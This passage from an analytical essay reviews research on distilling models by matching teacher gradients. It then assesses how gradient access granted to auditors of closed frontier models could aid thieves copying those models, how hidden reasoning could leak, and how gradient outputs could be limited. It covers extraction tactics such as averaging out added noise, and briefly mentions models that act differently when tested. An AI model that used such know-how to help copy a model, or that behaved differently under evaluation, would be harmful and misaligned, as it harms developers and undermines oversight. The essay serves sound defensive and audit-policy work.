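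The gradient adds far more when the copier receives only text. Each token in a reply is one of 100,000 possible tokens, so it contains at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits of information. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore contains at most 16,600 bits. One gradient with 16-bit entries takes up 65.5 million bits, nearly 4,000 times as many.

These counts are upper limits on how much the gradient can add, because many of its entries may be redundant, too hard for the student to fit or relevant only to embeddings that match no text. The models that Wang and colleagues studied have 768-entry embeddings, so the gradient for a 30-token sentence has 23,040 entries, while the probabilities of two classes contain only one independent number. Yet adding the gradients raised the average test score by only 0.4 points. The earlier limit of d + 1 value queries per gradient query assumes that the copier can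 send slightly perturbed inputs, so it doesn't apply to an interface that accepts only text.

### Experiments with BERT

BERT is a language model from 2018 that processes a whole text at once. Researchers usually fine-tune it, or train it further, to classify texts. Wang and colleagues used a 12-layer BERT as the teacher. The 6-layer student started as a copy of the teacher's embeddings and first six layers. They tested the student on four large tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

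The student learned from the labels, the teacher's softened probabilities and the gradient of the largest class probability. Wang and colleagues scaled each token's gradient to length 1 before comparing it with the teacher's. Their loss therefore compares the direction of each token's gradient but ignores its length, which indicates how much the token matters. Wu and colleagues do the reverse, comparing how much each token matters and ignoring the gradient's direction.

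The formula also has a flaw, because each network differentiates the probability of its own preferred class. In a two-class task, the gradients of the two probabilities are exact opposites, so when the student and teacher prefer different classes, the loss trains the student towards the reverse of the correct gradient. This probably did little harm, since the student and teacher seldom disagreed.

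The table compares four students. In SST-2, a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in MNLI it predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement is the percentage of texts to which the student and teacher give the same label. The saliency correlation, also in per cent, compares how much each word contributes to the two models' predictions.

| Student trained on | Average score | SST-2 agreement | SST-2 saliency correlation | MNLI agreement | MNLI saliency correlation |
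|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and probabilities | 83.1 | 93.7 | 31.2 | 87.9 | 15.8 |
| The same, plus hidden activations | 83.2 | 93.7 | 31.6 | 88.7 | 17.1 |
| Labels, probabilities and embedding gradients | 83.5 | 94.3 | 49.7 | 89.5 | 35.6 |
| All of these, plus gradients at hidden layers | 83.7 | 94.9 | 53.5 | 89.4 | 28.2 |

Gradient matching made the students' gradients much more like the teacher's but changed their predictions only slightly. Fidelity rose by 0.6 to 1.6 points, and the average score rose by 0.4 to 0.6. The teacher scored 85.0.

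Part of that gain may come from turning off dropout, a technique that sets random values in the network to zero during training and scales up the rest. Wang and colleagues turned it off because it distorts the student's gradients. If it removes each value with probability δ, the average gradient is approximately

∇f(x) + δ/(1 − δ) · diag(∇²f(x)) x

where diag keeps only the second derivatives along each axis. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, dropping the input 10% of the time raises the average slope from 2 to 2.22. In BERT, the average embedding gradient with dropout had a cosine of only 0.84 with the gradient without it.

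With dropout on, the best gradient-trained student's average score fell from 83.7 to 83.2, the same score as the student trained on hidden activations without gradients. Wang and colleagues don't give results for ordinary distillation without dropout, so we can't tell how much of the 0.5-point difference came from the gradients.

They also tried DistilBERT as the student. Its embeddings didn't match the teacher's, so they had to drop the embedding gradients and match gradients only at the hidden states of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text. The average score was 84.3, compared with 84.1 for matching those states without gradients.

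Wu and colleagues got larger gains with their attribution scores. They also used a 12-layer BERT teacher and a 6-layer student, but evaluated the method on eight GLUE tasks. Adding attributions to ordinary distillation raised the average score from 81.6 to 83.4 on the development data, which they used to tune the method, and from 78.6 to 79.6 on the test data.

In the main experiments, a single step replaced the average over the path in Integrated Gradients to save computation. That step is at the actual text in the formula, so the method uses the ordinary input gradient there. With up to eight steps, the results fluctuated but did not clearly improve. The attributions could partly replace the teacher's probabilities. On RTE, a small test of whether one text implies another, a student trained on labels and attributions reached 68.6%, compared with 67.5% for labels and probabilities and 70.9%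 for all three.

Jafari and colleagues use gradients to choose inputs instead of matching them. They take a training text and move its embeddings in the direction that most increases the squared difference between the teacher's and student's outputs. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs at these new points. The squared difference is a single number, so the method avoids computing a Jacobian for every output, which they consider impractical with a large vocabulary. The teacher was RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, and the student was DistilRoBERTa, a compressed 6-layer model.

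The table shows scores on some GLUE tasks without and with each method. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the MRPC task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Task | Attribution matching, test data | Inputs chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 42.3 → 47.0 | 56.6 → 60.5 |
| RTE | 65.0 → 65.8 | 65.7 → 71.1 |
| MRPC | 86.3 → 87.1 | 84.1 → 87.3 |
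| MNLI | 82.7 → 83.1 | 84.1 → 85.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.0 → 91.8 | 92.8 → 92.5 |
| Average over all tasks | 78.6 → 79.6 | 78.8 → 80.3 |

CoLA contributes more than half of the average gain from attributions, and CoLA, RTE and MRPC together contribute about 90% of the average gain from choosing inputs. These three tasks have a few thousand training examples each, so the results may fit the pattern that derivatives help most when data is scarce. But their evaluation sets are also small. RTE's development set has 277 examples, so the two accuracies in the right-hand column correspond to 182 and 197 correct answers.

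Neither method helped on SST-2. Wu and colleagues suggest its sentences are so short that the student already learns from the teacher's probabilities which words matter.

Jafari and colleagues also repeated their experiment with 5% or 10% of the data for each task. The gain shrank to 0.9 points (71.9 without the method, 72.8 with it), and about half of that came from RTE. The gain should have grown if choosing inputs by gradient mainly made up for missing data. It is unclear whether the student without the method learned from RoBERTa-large or only from the labels, so the gain may include the benefit of ordinary distillation.

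### Perturbed inputs in pretraining

Decoder models, the kind behind chatbots, predict each token from the tokens before it. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders from scratch on a teacher's predictions for perturbed text. They used only the teacher's outputs, but by the earlier noise argument, giving both models the same perturbed text could also lead the student to match the teacher's slopes.

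To apply the same perturbation to models of different widths, the method represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for that token and 0 for all others. It replaces this list with a weighted mix of several tokens, and each model multiplies the mix by its own embedding table. The noise version adds small random weights for eight random tokens. The other versions blend two documents position by position or merge neighbouring tokens into one position. The student trained on perturbed text early in the run and on ordinary text for the rest.

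The table shows how much each perturbation, at its best settings, reduced the student's loss on ordinary text compared with standard distillation. The smaller student's teacher had 1.7 billion weights, and the larger student's teacher had 1.5 billion.

| Perturbation | Student with 135 million weights | Student with 0.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Two documents blended | 0.018 | 0.012 |
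| Neighbouring tokens merged | 0.025 | 0.020 |

The loss is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), so a reduction of 0.025 nats means that the student gives the correct next token about 2.5% more probability on average. The gain is small, but standard distillation improved on training without a teacher by only 0.017 nats for the smaller student. For the larger student, merging neighbouring tokens also raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 52.5% to 53.5%.

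Cai and colleagues conclude that their students don't learn the teacher's local response to the noise, which is what Jacobian matching would teach them. They measured how each model's prediction changed after a small step in the direction of the noise. The correlation between the teacher's change and the student's was at most about 0.03, whether or not the student had trained with noise.

Their other experiments support this conclusion. The noise derivation depends on both networks receiving the same noise. If they receive independent noise, ξ and ξ′, the first-order calculation gives

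E[(T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ′))²] ≈ r² + σ²‖∇T‖² + σ²‖∇S‖²

With independent noise, the term −2σ²∇T·∇S, which favoured matching the teacher's slopes, averages to zero. The remaining terms push the student's slopes towards zero. The experiments used a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the same reasoning applies. If slope matching caused the gain, independent noise should have removed it. Instead, the average gain over three runs was 0.017 nats with independent noise and 0.015 with shared noise.

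Adding noise only to the teacher's input kept about 90% of the gain, even though the loss then doesn't depend on the student's slopes. Adding it only to the student's input kept about a third.

The gain must therefore have another cause. Noise makes the teacher's predictions less certain, but when its predictions on clean text were made equally uncertain, the gain was at most 0.003 nats. Starting with a weaker teacher didn't help either. Cai and colleagues suggest that random targets prevent the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions, so it learns the stable patterns instead. When they averaged four noisy predictions into one target, the gain fell from 0.012 to 0.008 nats. This fits their explanation, but the gain from noise varied by as much as 0.008 nats between runs.

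The gain from noise also didn't depend much on the amount of data, unlike the benefit of Jacobian matching on CIFAR-100. When the smaller student trained 16 times on the same 262 million tokens, noise reduced the loss by 0.020 to 0.023 nats, compared with 0.020 on fresh text with the same regularisation.

These results show that a teacher's outputs at points between ordinary tokens can be useful for training. Cai and colleagues never gave the student the teacher's gradients, so they didn't test whether those would also help.

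### Do similar outputs imply similar Jacobians?

A student can match its teacher's outputs closely and still have very different Jacobians, which is a reason to match the Jacobians separately. Meidler and colleagues give a simple example, with the teacher f(x) = x and the student x + ε sin(x/ε²). For ε = 0.01, their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes differ by as much as 100.

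Meidler and colleagues also compared two real image generators. SDXL-Base turns random noise and a text prompt into an image in 20 steps, and SDXL-Lightning, a student distilled from it, takes four. They gave both models the same noise for each of 100 prompts. Each model produces a latent image, a list of 65,536 numbers that another network turns into pixels, and they took its derivatives with respect to the prompt's embedding. The full Jacobian was too large, so they compared ten random vector-Jacobian products per prompt.

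The errors below are relative to the size of the student's own outputs or derivatives.

| Prompts | Output error | Jacobian error |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, without outliers | 0.67 | 1.60 |
| Cinematic images, without outliers | 0.69 | 2.45 |
| Dark fantasy, without outliers | 0.62 | 1.81 |
| Cartoons, without outliers | 0.92 | 3.75 |
| All styles, without 16 outliers | 0.75 | 3.27 |
| All 100 prompts | 0.75 | 25.09 |

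The Jacobian error was about four times the output error without the outliers and 33 times with them. The output error predicted the Jacobian error for a particular prompt poorly. For a photograph of a boy on a beach, the output error was 0.67 and the Jacobian error was 1.03, while for a cartoon of a child flying a kite they were 0.92 and 182.5. Meidler and colleagues suggest that the largest Jacobian errors may occur when the two models produce visibly different pictures.

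A Jacobian error of 3.27 can't come from wrong directions alone. Two unrelated lists of derivatives with equal magnitude have a relative difference of about 1.41, so the teacher's derivatives must typically be at least about twice as large as the student's. A loss that compared only the directions of the gradients would miss this difference in size.

By the same standard, an output error of 0.75 is large. SDXL-Lightning is a useful image generator, but its individual images don't closely match its teacher's. We can therefore conclude from the measurements that a widely used kind of distillation can leave the Jacobian very wrong, but we can't tell how wrong it would be if the outputs matched closely.

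In the language-model experiments, matching outputs evidently left the gradients largely unconstrained, as the example with z and z² would suggest. After ordinary distillation, Wang and colleagues' student agreed with its teacher on 93.7% of film reviews, but the saliency correlation was only 31.2%. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, even the students trained by standard distillation responded to small perturbations almost completely differently from the teacher.

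According to Meidler and colleagues, none of the widely used methods for distilling diffusion models such as SDXL penalises differences between Jacobians. *Mean Flow Distillation* (2026) describes a related method for image generators that deliberately leaves out the teacher's Jacobian. The student's images pass through the teacher during training, so computing the student's exact update would require backpropagating through the teacher. Including this step changed the update's direction greatly, and the paper argues that leaving the step out gives a cleaner signal. This suggests that a large generator's Jacobian can be a poor guide for training, although the paper doesn't test having the student match it.

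*CLIP-KD* (2023) uses the term "gradient distillation" for a different method. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for captions, which learn to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. The method matches the derivatives of the training loss with respect to these embeddings. These derivatives can be calculated from the embeddings without backpropagating through either network, so they contain no information about how the embeddings respond to a change in the image or caption.

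### Second derivatives through attention

Training a language model to match gradients requires double backpropagation through attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. For each token, attention computes a score sᵢ for every token it can use, turns the scores into weights aᵢ with a softmax and takes a weighted average. If gᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ, the first backward pass computes

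∂f/∂sᵢ = aᵢ (gᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ)

Double backpropagation then differentiates this expression with respect to the student's parameters, which affect both a and g. Unlike a ReLU, the softmax is curved, so this step adds second-derivative terms within each attention layer.

Matching one gradient per text roughly doubles the computation, by the earlier count. Wang and colleagues measured a similar increase on MNLI, where training took about 7.5 hours with gradient matching and 3.7 without.

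Memory may be a bigger problem for large models. Standard attention stores one weight for every pair of tokens, in every layer and in each of several parallel units called heads. With 32 layers, 32 heads and 1,000 tokens, that is about a billion weights, or 2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. With 32,000 tokens, the weights would take about 2.1 terabytes, and double backpropagation needs a similar amount of additional memory for the derivatives of the scores.

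Modern training software avoids storing these weights by computing attention in small blocks and recomputing the blocks during the backward pass. But this optimised code often includes only the first derivative, so someone would have to write the second by hand or use the slower standard version. Recomputing one layer at a time would reduce the 2.1 terabytes to about 66 gigabytes, but would require more computation.

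Training can also avoid second derivatives by running the student on the text twice, once with the original embeddings and once with slightly shifted ones, and matching the change in its outputs to the change in the teacher's. The shift has to be large enough not to be lost in 16-bit rounding.

Storing the teacher's gradients in advance is feasible for a small training run. Cai and colleagues used 4.2 billion tokens for their smaller student. For a run of that size, storing one gradient for each text would take about 34 terabytes at width 4,096 and 16-bit precision. Full logits over a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 840 terabytes at the same precision.

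### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have published an experiment that matches input gradients in a decoder language model. The BERT teachers had 110 million weights, and RoBERTa-large has about 355 million. The students in the BERT and RoBERTa experiments were all classifiers that started from pretrained weights. Nor has anyone measured how much less text a language-model student needs when it trains on the teacher's gradients. Directional derivatives between tokens are also untested as a training target when the teacher and student have different tokenizers.

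A direct test would train the same decoder on the same texts with and without one teacher gradient per text, and repeat this with different amounts of text. It would also vary whether the student otherwise receives full logits, a few top probabilities, or only sampled text. No existing experiment covers the sampled-text case, which is especially important for closed models because a gradient there could add thousands of times more numbers than the student already has.

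## What gradient access to a closed model would add for a thief

Without that experiment, we can only estimate how much input gradients would help someone copy a closed language model. The answer depends on what the copier already has, which recent disclosures by AI laboratories show fairly clearly.

### Who might receive gradients

Customers of closed models receive text. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens and perhaps to a few alternatives. It isn't publicly known whether any developer of a closed frontier model gives input gradients to selected outsiders. The most likely recipients are independent evaluators working inside the companies, an arrangement that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

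In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that include access to source code and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). One of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had pledged.

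Anyone who can run their own code on a checkpoint can compute input gradients. But an evaluator with access to a checkpoint may only be allowed to run approved tests on it, and one who can compute gradients may have to leave them on the company's machines. Public accounts of these arrangements don't make clear whether either restriction applies.

### What the distillation campaigns collected

In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models, as Kobie (2026) recounts in *What is AI distillation?*. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for three campaigns against its Claude models, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

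| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by autonomous agents, tool use |

Anthropic made the attributions itself, based on IP addresses, account metadata and reports from other companies. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

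Everything in the table is text. DeepSeek, for example, prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade answers against a list of criteria. Anthropic mentions neither log-probabilities nor gradients.

Later campaigns sought more revealing text, namely the intermediate reasoning that many models write out and their developers hide from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in July 2026, to make its models reveal this reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling such transcripts the most valuable data for distillers.

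Kobie reports that a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI describes billions of tokens collected over millions of queries. In October, however, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave the company's own early estimate that its new defences reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

### Why the gain could be large

On image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries at least tenfold in most of Milli and colleagues' tests where the student's architecture suited the teacher. MEGEX, which used gradients only to choose its queries, needed an eighth as many queries as the output-only method it was compared with. If a tenfold reduction carried over to language models, it would make up for a 90% cut in the data a thief could collect, but making up for a 99% cut would take a hundredfold reduction.

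Nobody has tested whether the idea carries over, but the size of a gradient makes it plausible. By the earlier calculation, one gradient for a 1,000-token text takes up nearly 4,000 times as many bits as a 1,000-token reply can contain. The ratio is smaller if the service also returns log-probabilities. With 20 candidate tokens at each position and a 16-bit log-probability for each, a reply contains about 650,000 bits, and the gradient is only about 100 times larger.

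Log-probabilities also save the thief a good deal of sampling. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.3, a thief who sees only sampled text would need about 2,100 samples at that position to estimate the probability with a standard error of 0.01, whereas it can be calculated directly from one log-probability. Comparing gradients with text alone would therefore exaggerate what gradients add for a thief who could get log-probabilities.

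The argument from scarcity also depends on the thief getting gradients for most of the prompts. Text comes from thousands of anonymous accounts, whereas gradients would probably go to a few named evaluators. A thief who took over an evaluator's account would more likely have a lot of text and a few gradients. Suppose the thief has a million replies, 10,000 of them with gradients, and each reply with a gradient is worth ten ordinary replies. The collection is then worth 1.09 million ordinary replies, a gain of 9%. If each were worth a hundred, the gradients would roughly double the collection's value. This calculation treats replies as interchangeable, but it shows that the number of gradients released may matter as much as the value of each one.

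Text from closed models may not stay scarce either. IBTimes UK repeats unverified claims from anonymous sources that Anthropic's restrictions led Chinese laboratories to turn to OpenAI's models instead.

Using gradients to choose queries seems less promising for text. MEGEX needed the teacher's gradients because it had no suitable images and had to generate its own. A thief copying a language model can write sensible prompts. In the disclosed campaigns, the attackers picked a skill they wanted to copy and sent many variations of prompts that exercised it. A thief can also look for informative prompts without the teacher's gradients by comparing two models of their own, as in *Disguide*.

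Gradients could also expose hidden text if the interface is badly designed. A model that reasons before it answers processes the user's prompt, the developer's hidden instructions and its own hidden reasoning as one sequence. If the service returned a gradient for every token in that sequence, the number of gradients would reveal how long the hidden parts were, and their values might reveal something about the content. An owner can avoid most of this by returning gradients only for tokens that the user wrote. Those gradients still depend on the hidden text, though, and how much they reveal about it is an open question.

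### Why the gain could be small

In Milli and colleagues' experiments, the saving fell from at least 100-fold to tenfold as the networks grew. If the decline continued, little would remain for a model thousands of times larger. But two network sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger networks also had a different accuracy target. The results are good evidence against assuming a hundredfold saving for a language model, but we can't tell from them whether the true saving would be tenfold, twofold or nothing.

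The same caution applies to the reversal on CIFAR-100, where gradients lowered accuracy once the student had all the training images. A thief can test the student on prompts held back from training and drop the gradient term if it makes the student worse. So with plentiful data, gradients may not help a competent thief, but they needn't do harm, as in option pricing.

A stronger reason to expect a small gain is that the student would already be trained. The companies that Anthropic accused already had capable models, which they wanted to improve. In the closest experiments, which used BERT, matching gradients or attribution scores improved pretrained students only slightly. Those students were small classifiers, so the result may not hold for a large model that writes text.

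OpenAI has tested how much a pretrained student gains from a different extra signal, the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes two versions of the same student, trained on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. It also reports that after further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning, that student did better only when it could use the most computation tested, and the other did better with less computation.

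OpenAI still concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit how much cyber capability a copy acquires. The study concerns text, so it doesn't measure how much a gradient would help. But it shows that an early advantage from a richer signal can shrink or reverse once the student learns from its own attempts, which is a reason to test any gradient-trained student after that stage too.

A thief who wants a general assistant needs examples of many different tasks, which could make gradients either less useful or more. A gradient describes the teacher's behaviour only near one prompt, so one taken at a request to fix a spreadsheet formula is unlikely to help with translating a contract. But covering many tasks also leaves fewer examples for each. If a thief spread 100,000 queries evenly over 10,000 kinds of task, each would get ten, and on CIFAR-100 gradients helped most at around five or ten images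 per class.

Open-ended replies are a bigger problem for the thief. Suppose a prompt asks for a sorting function in Python, and the interface returns the function along with the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much less likely this same reply would be if the prompt asked for Ruby, but it doesn't contain the Ruby function that the teacher would write instead. The thief could get that function with one ordinary query that changes "Python" to "Ruby". With a two-class classifier, the gradient can predict the new answer, because when the probability of one answer falls, the probability of the other rises. This suggests that a gradient may replace far fewer queries for a model that writes text than for one that classifies it, though this too is reasoning rather than an experimental result.

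The cost of double backpropagation, on the other hand, would hardly deter a serious thief. Ordinary training of a student with 30 billion weights on 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, or 2.9 × 10²¹ in total. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 2,000 hours, which would cost $4,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A company that trains its own models could easily afford double that. Even if slow attention code made training ten times as expensive, it would cost about $40,000. Memory and programming effort would be bigger obstacles than the price.

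A thief who received raw gradients from a closed model would also lack its embedding table, and so wouldn't know which direction in the embedding space leads from one token to another. The owner could accidentally remove this obstacle by returning the estimated effect of swapping one token for another. Those scores wouldn't depend on the embedding coordinates, so they would be easier for an auditor to use but also easier for a thief to train on.

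### Why auditors want more than text

Withholding gradients from everyone would keep them from thieves but would also hinder auditors. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see inside a model. With its weights, activations and gradients, they can search for failures more effectively, interpret the model's behaviour and test what fine-tuning would change. Casper and colleagues also asked for information about how the developer built and deployed the model, and discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards for such access.

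Text queries may not be enough to find rare failures. Suppose one prompt in ten million leads to a dangerous reply. An auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce about a hundred such replies in that time. With input gradients, the auditor can estimate which changes to a prompt would make a given reply more likely, instead of searching at random. In Chan and colleagues' tests, a few steps of gradient-guided search defeated an ordinary image classifier.

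*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, 2023) examined what kinds of access outside researchers need. Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. Bucknall and Trager proposed research interfaces that offer more access than commercial ones.

More recent proposals emphasise the interface less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses it internally. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A third concern is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently.

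Input gradients would help with only part of this. They can speed up the search for harmful prompts, but they reveal nothing about a company's monitoring. Hidden activations may be more useful for studying evaluation awareness, and fine-tuning tests need gradients with respect to the weights. "White-box access" covers several signals that an owner could grant separately, so the owner can ask which signal a particular audit needs.

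### Ways to release less than the full gradient

An audit usually produces a conclusion rather than a collection of gradients. The table shows how much data would leave the developer in an audit of 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, for a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings and 16-bit numbers.

| What the auditor takes away | Size |
|---|---|
| Full gradients | 82 gigabytes |
| One gradient length per token | 20 megabytes |
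| Ten projections per prompt | 200 kilobytes |
| One score per prompt | 20 kilobytes |
| One statistic for the whole audit | 2 bytes |

For comparison, 10,000 text replies of 1,000 tokens each contain at most 21 megabytes. These sizes are upper limits on how much a thief could learn, but a small file can still be more useful than a larger one.

Oksuz and colleagues compare twelve defences against attacks that exploit explanations. They do not test statistics computed by the developer, gradient lengths or projections, so most of the evidence on these comes from experiments done for other purposes.

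An auditor can specify a statistical analysis for the developer to run on its own machines, and receive only the result. The small size of the result limits what a thief could learn, so the protection doesn't depend on guessing how they would use the data. Ten thousand 16-bit scores contain at most 160,000 bits, about as much as ten text replies, whatever the analysis computed. The limit has to apply to all analyses together, since an auditor could otherwise extract any amount of data by running many small ones.

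The disadvantage is that the auditor has to trust the developer. The developer might run the analysis on the wrong checkpoint, and even an honest developer can make mistakes that a final number would hide. For example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes when a model is confident, so an average close to zero could be mistaken for evidence that the model is insensitive to changes in the prompt. An auditor who saw the individual gradients would be more likely to notice the mistake.

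Evaluators could inspect the gradients inside the company and take away only their findings. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement of its own, in which evaluators get deep access to information it can't publish and share their evidence and conclusions. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what reaches the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. Having specific claims to test would also make it easier to decide in advance which statistics an audit needs.

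**Gradient lengths.** Returning only the length of each token's gradient cuts the data 4,096-fold, but it may reduce what a student could learn by much less. Wu and colleagues' attribution scores, which are also one length per token, raised their student's average test score by a full point. Wang and colleagues' student gained less from matching the full direction of each token's gradient, although the two studies used different tasks and training methods.

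Releasing only a gradient's length also does little to protect the training data. In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, which Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers used a gradient explanation to tell whether a record had been in the training set. They often needed only the spread of the explanation's entries, or a closely related length. An attack that used the whole explanation did only slightly better.

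Projecting the gradient onto the direction from one token to another approximates the change in log-probability from replacing the first with the second. Anyone with access to log-probabilities could measure that change with two ordinary queries, so each such projection should reveal little more than an ordinary answer does. Fisher and colleagues' random-feature model is consistent with this, because each directional derivative moved the error peak as one more data point would.

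A projection along a random direction is safer still, but mostly because it contains so little information. The gradient in the table has 4.1 million entries per prompt, so ten random projections capture on average about 0.00024% of its squared length, and the auditor would learn almost nothing about any particular word. Choosing the directions solves this, but the auditor then loses the main advantage of a full gradient, which is that it estimates the effects of all possible swaps at once.

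A student can still learn from only a few projections per training step. Czarnecki and colleagues used single random projections in their game-playing experiments, and Amin and colleagues' students did about as well with one row of the Hessian per step as with more. Both groups drew new projections during training. An owner could instead fix one direction per prompt, so that repeating a prompt would return the same number, but these experiments didn't test that.

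A request quota is easy to enforce on a named evaluator but much harder to enforce on the public. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed, one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that an attack needing few queries can look like normal use.

A limit on gradient queries would be hard to set. Ten queries with gradients were enough to copy Milli and colleagues' MNIST network to 95% accuracy, but a thorough audit could need many more. If a search for one kind of harmful reply took 500 gradients, an audit covering 1,000 kinds would need 500,000. A quota low enough to stop a thief might therefore stop the audit too. If the search ran on the developer's machines, it could use all 500,000 gradients and output only the prompts it found.

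A limit on data volume would catch large-scale copying more reliably than a limit on requests. One gradient for each of 16 million 1,000-token prompts would total about 131 terabytes, while 1,000-token replies to the same prompts would total about 64 gigabytes as plain text. A legitimate audit is unlikely to need to export that much gradient data.

If the owner adds random noise to each gradient as a defence, a thief can request the same gradient many times and average the noise out. When the noise in each entry is as large as the entry itself, averaging 100 requests reduces the error to a tenth of the entry's size. The owner can prevent this by returning the same noise every time someone sends the same prompt. A student trained on many different prompts may still average the noise across them, much as Huge and Savine's networks learned accurate slopes from single simulated paths.

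Tests of altered explanations have given mixed results. In the extraction experiments, smoothing or perturbing explanations did little to hinder students that trained on them, though smoothing disrupted MEGEX's choice of queries on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues review two more encouraging results:

- Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise to limit what any one record can reveal, reduced extraction towards the level reached without counterfactuals. They remained partly useful to the people they were meant for.
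- In a study called DeepLeak, clipping, masking and noise reduced leaks about training-set membership by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. The researchers didn't test whether this also made the model harder to copy.

Neither result concerns a language model. Noise strong enough to protect a model would also make an auditor's search less reliable, so a fair test would have to measure both effects at the same noise level.

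Protecting one kind of output also doesn't protect another. MemGuard, a defence against membership attacks, adds noise to a classifier's probabilities but leaves its explanations unchanged. Attackers who also had the explanations therefore still scored 0.872 to 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarly, if an owner adds noise to gradients but returns exact log-probabilities, a thief can still estimate some slopes from the log-probabilities.

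Anything an auditor takes away can leak later. The developer's quotas and monitoring don't cover gradients saved on an evaluator's computer, and a thief who stole them could use them without querying the model. For explanation reports in general, Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, restricted access, audit logs and limits on how long the reports are kept. The same precautions would suit stored gradients, but keeping the gradients on the developer's machines avoids creating the extra copy.
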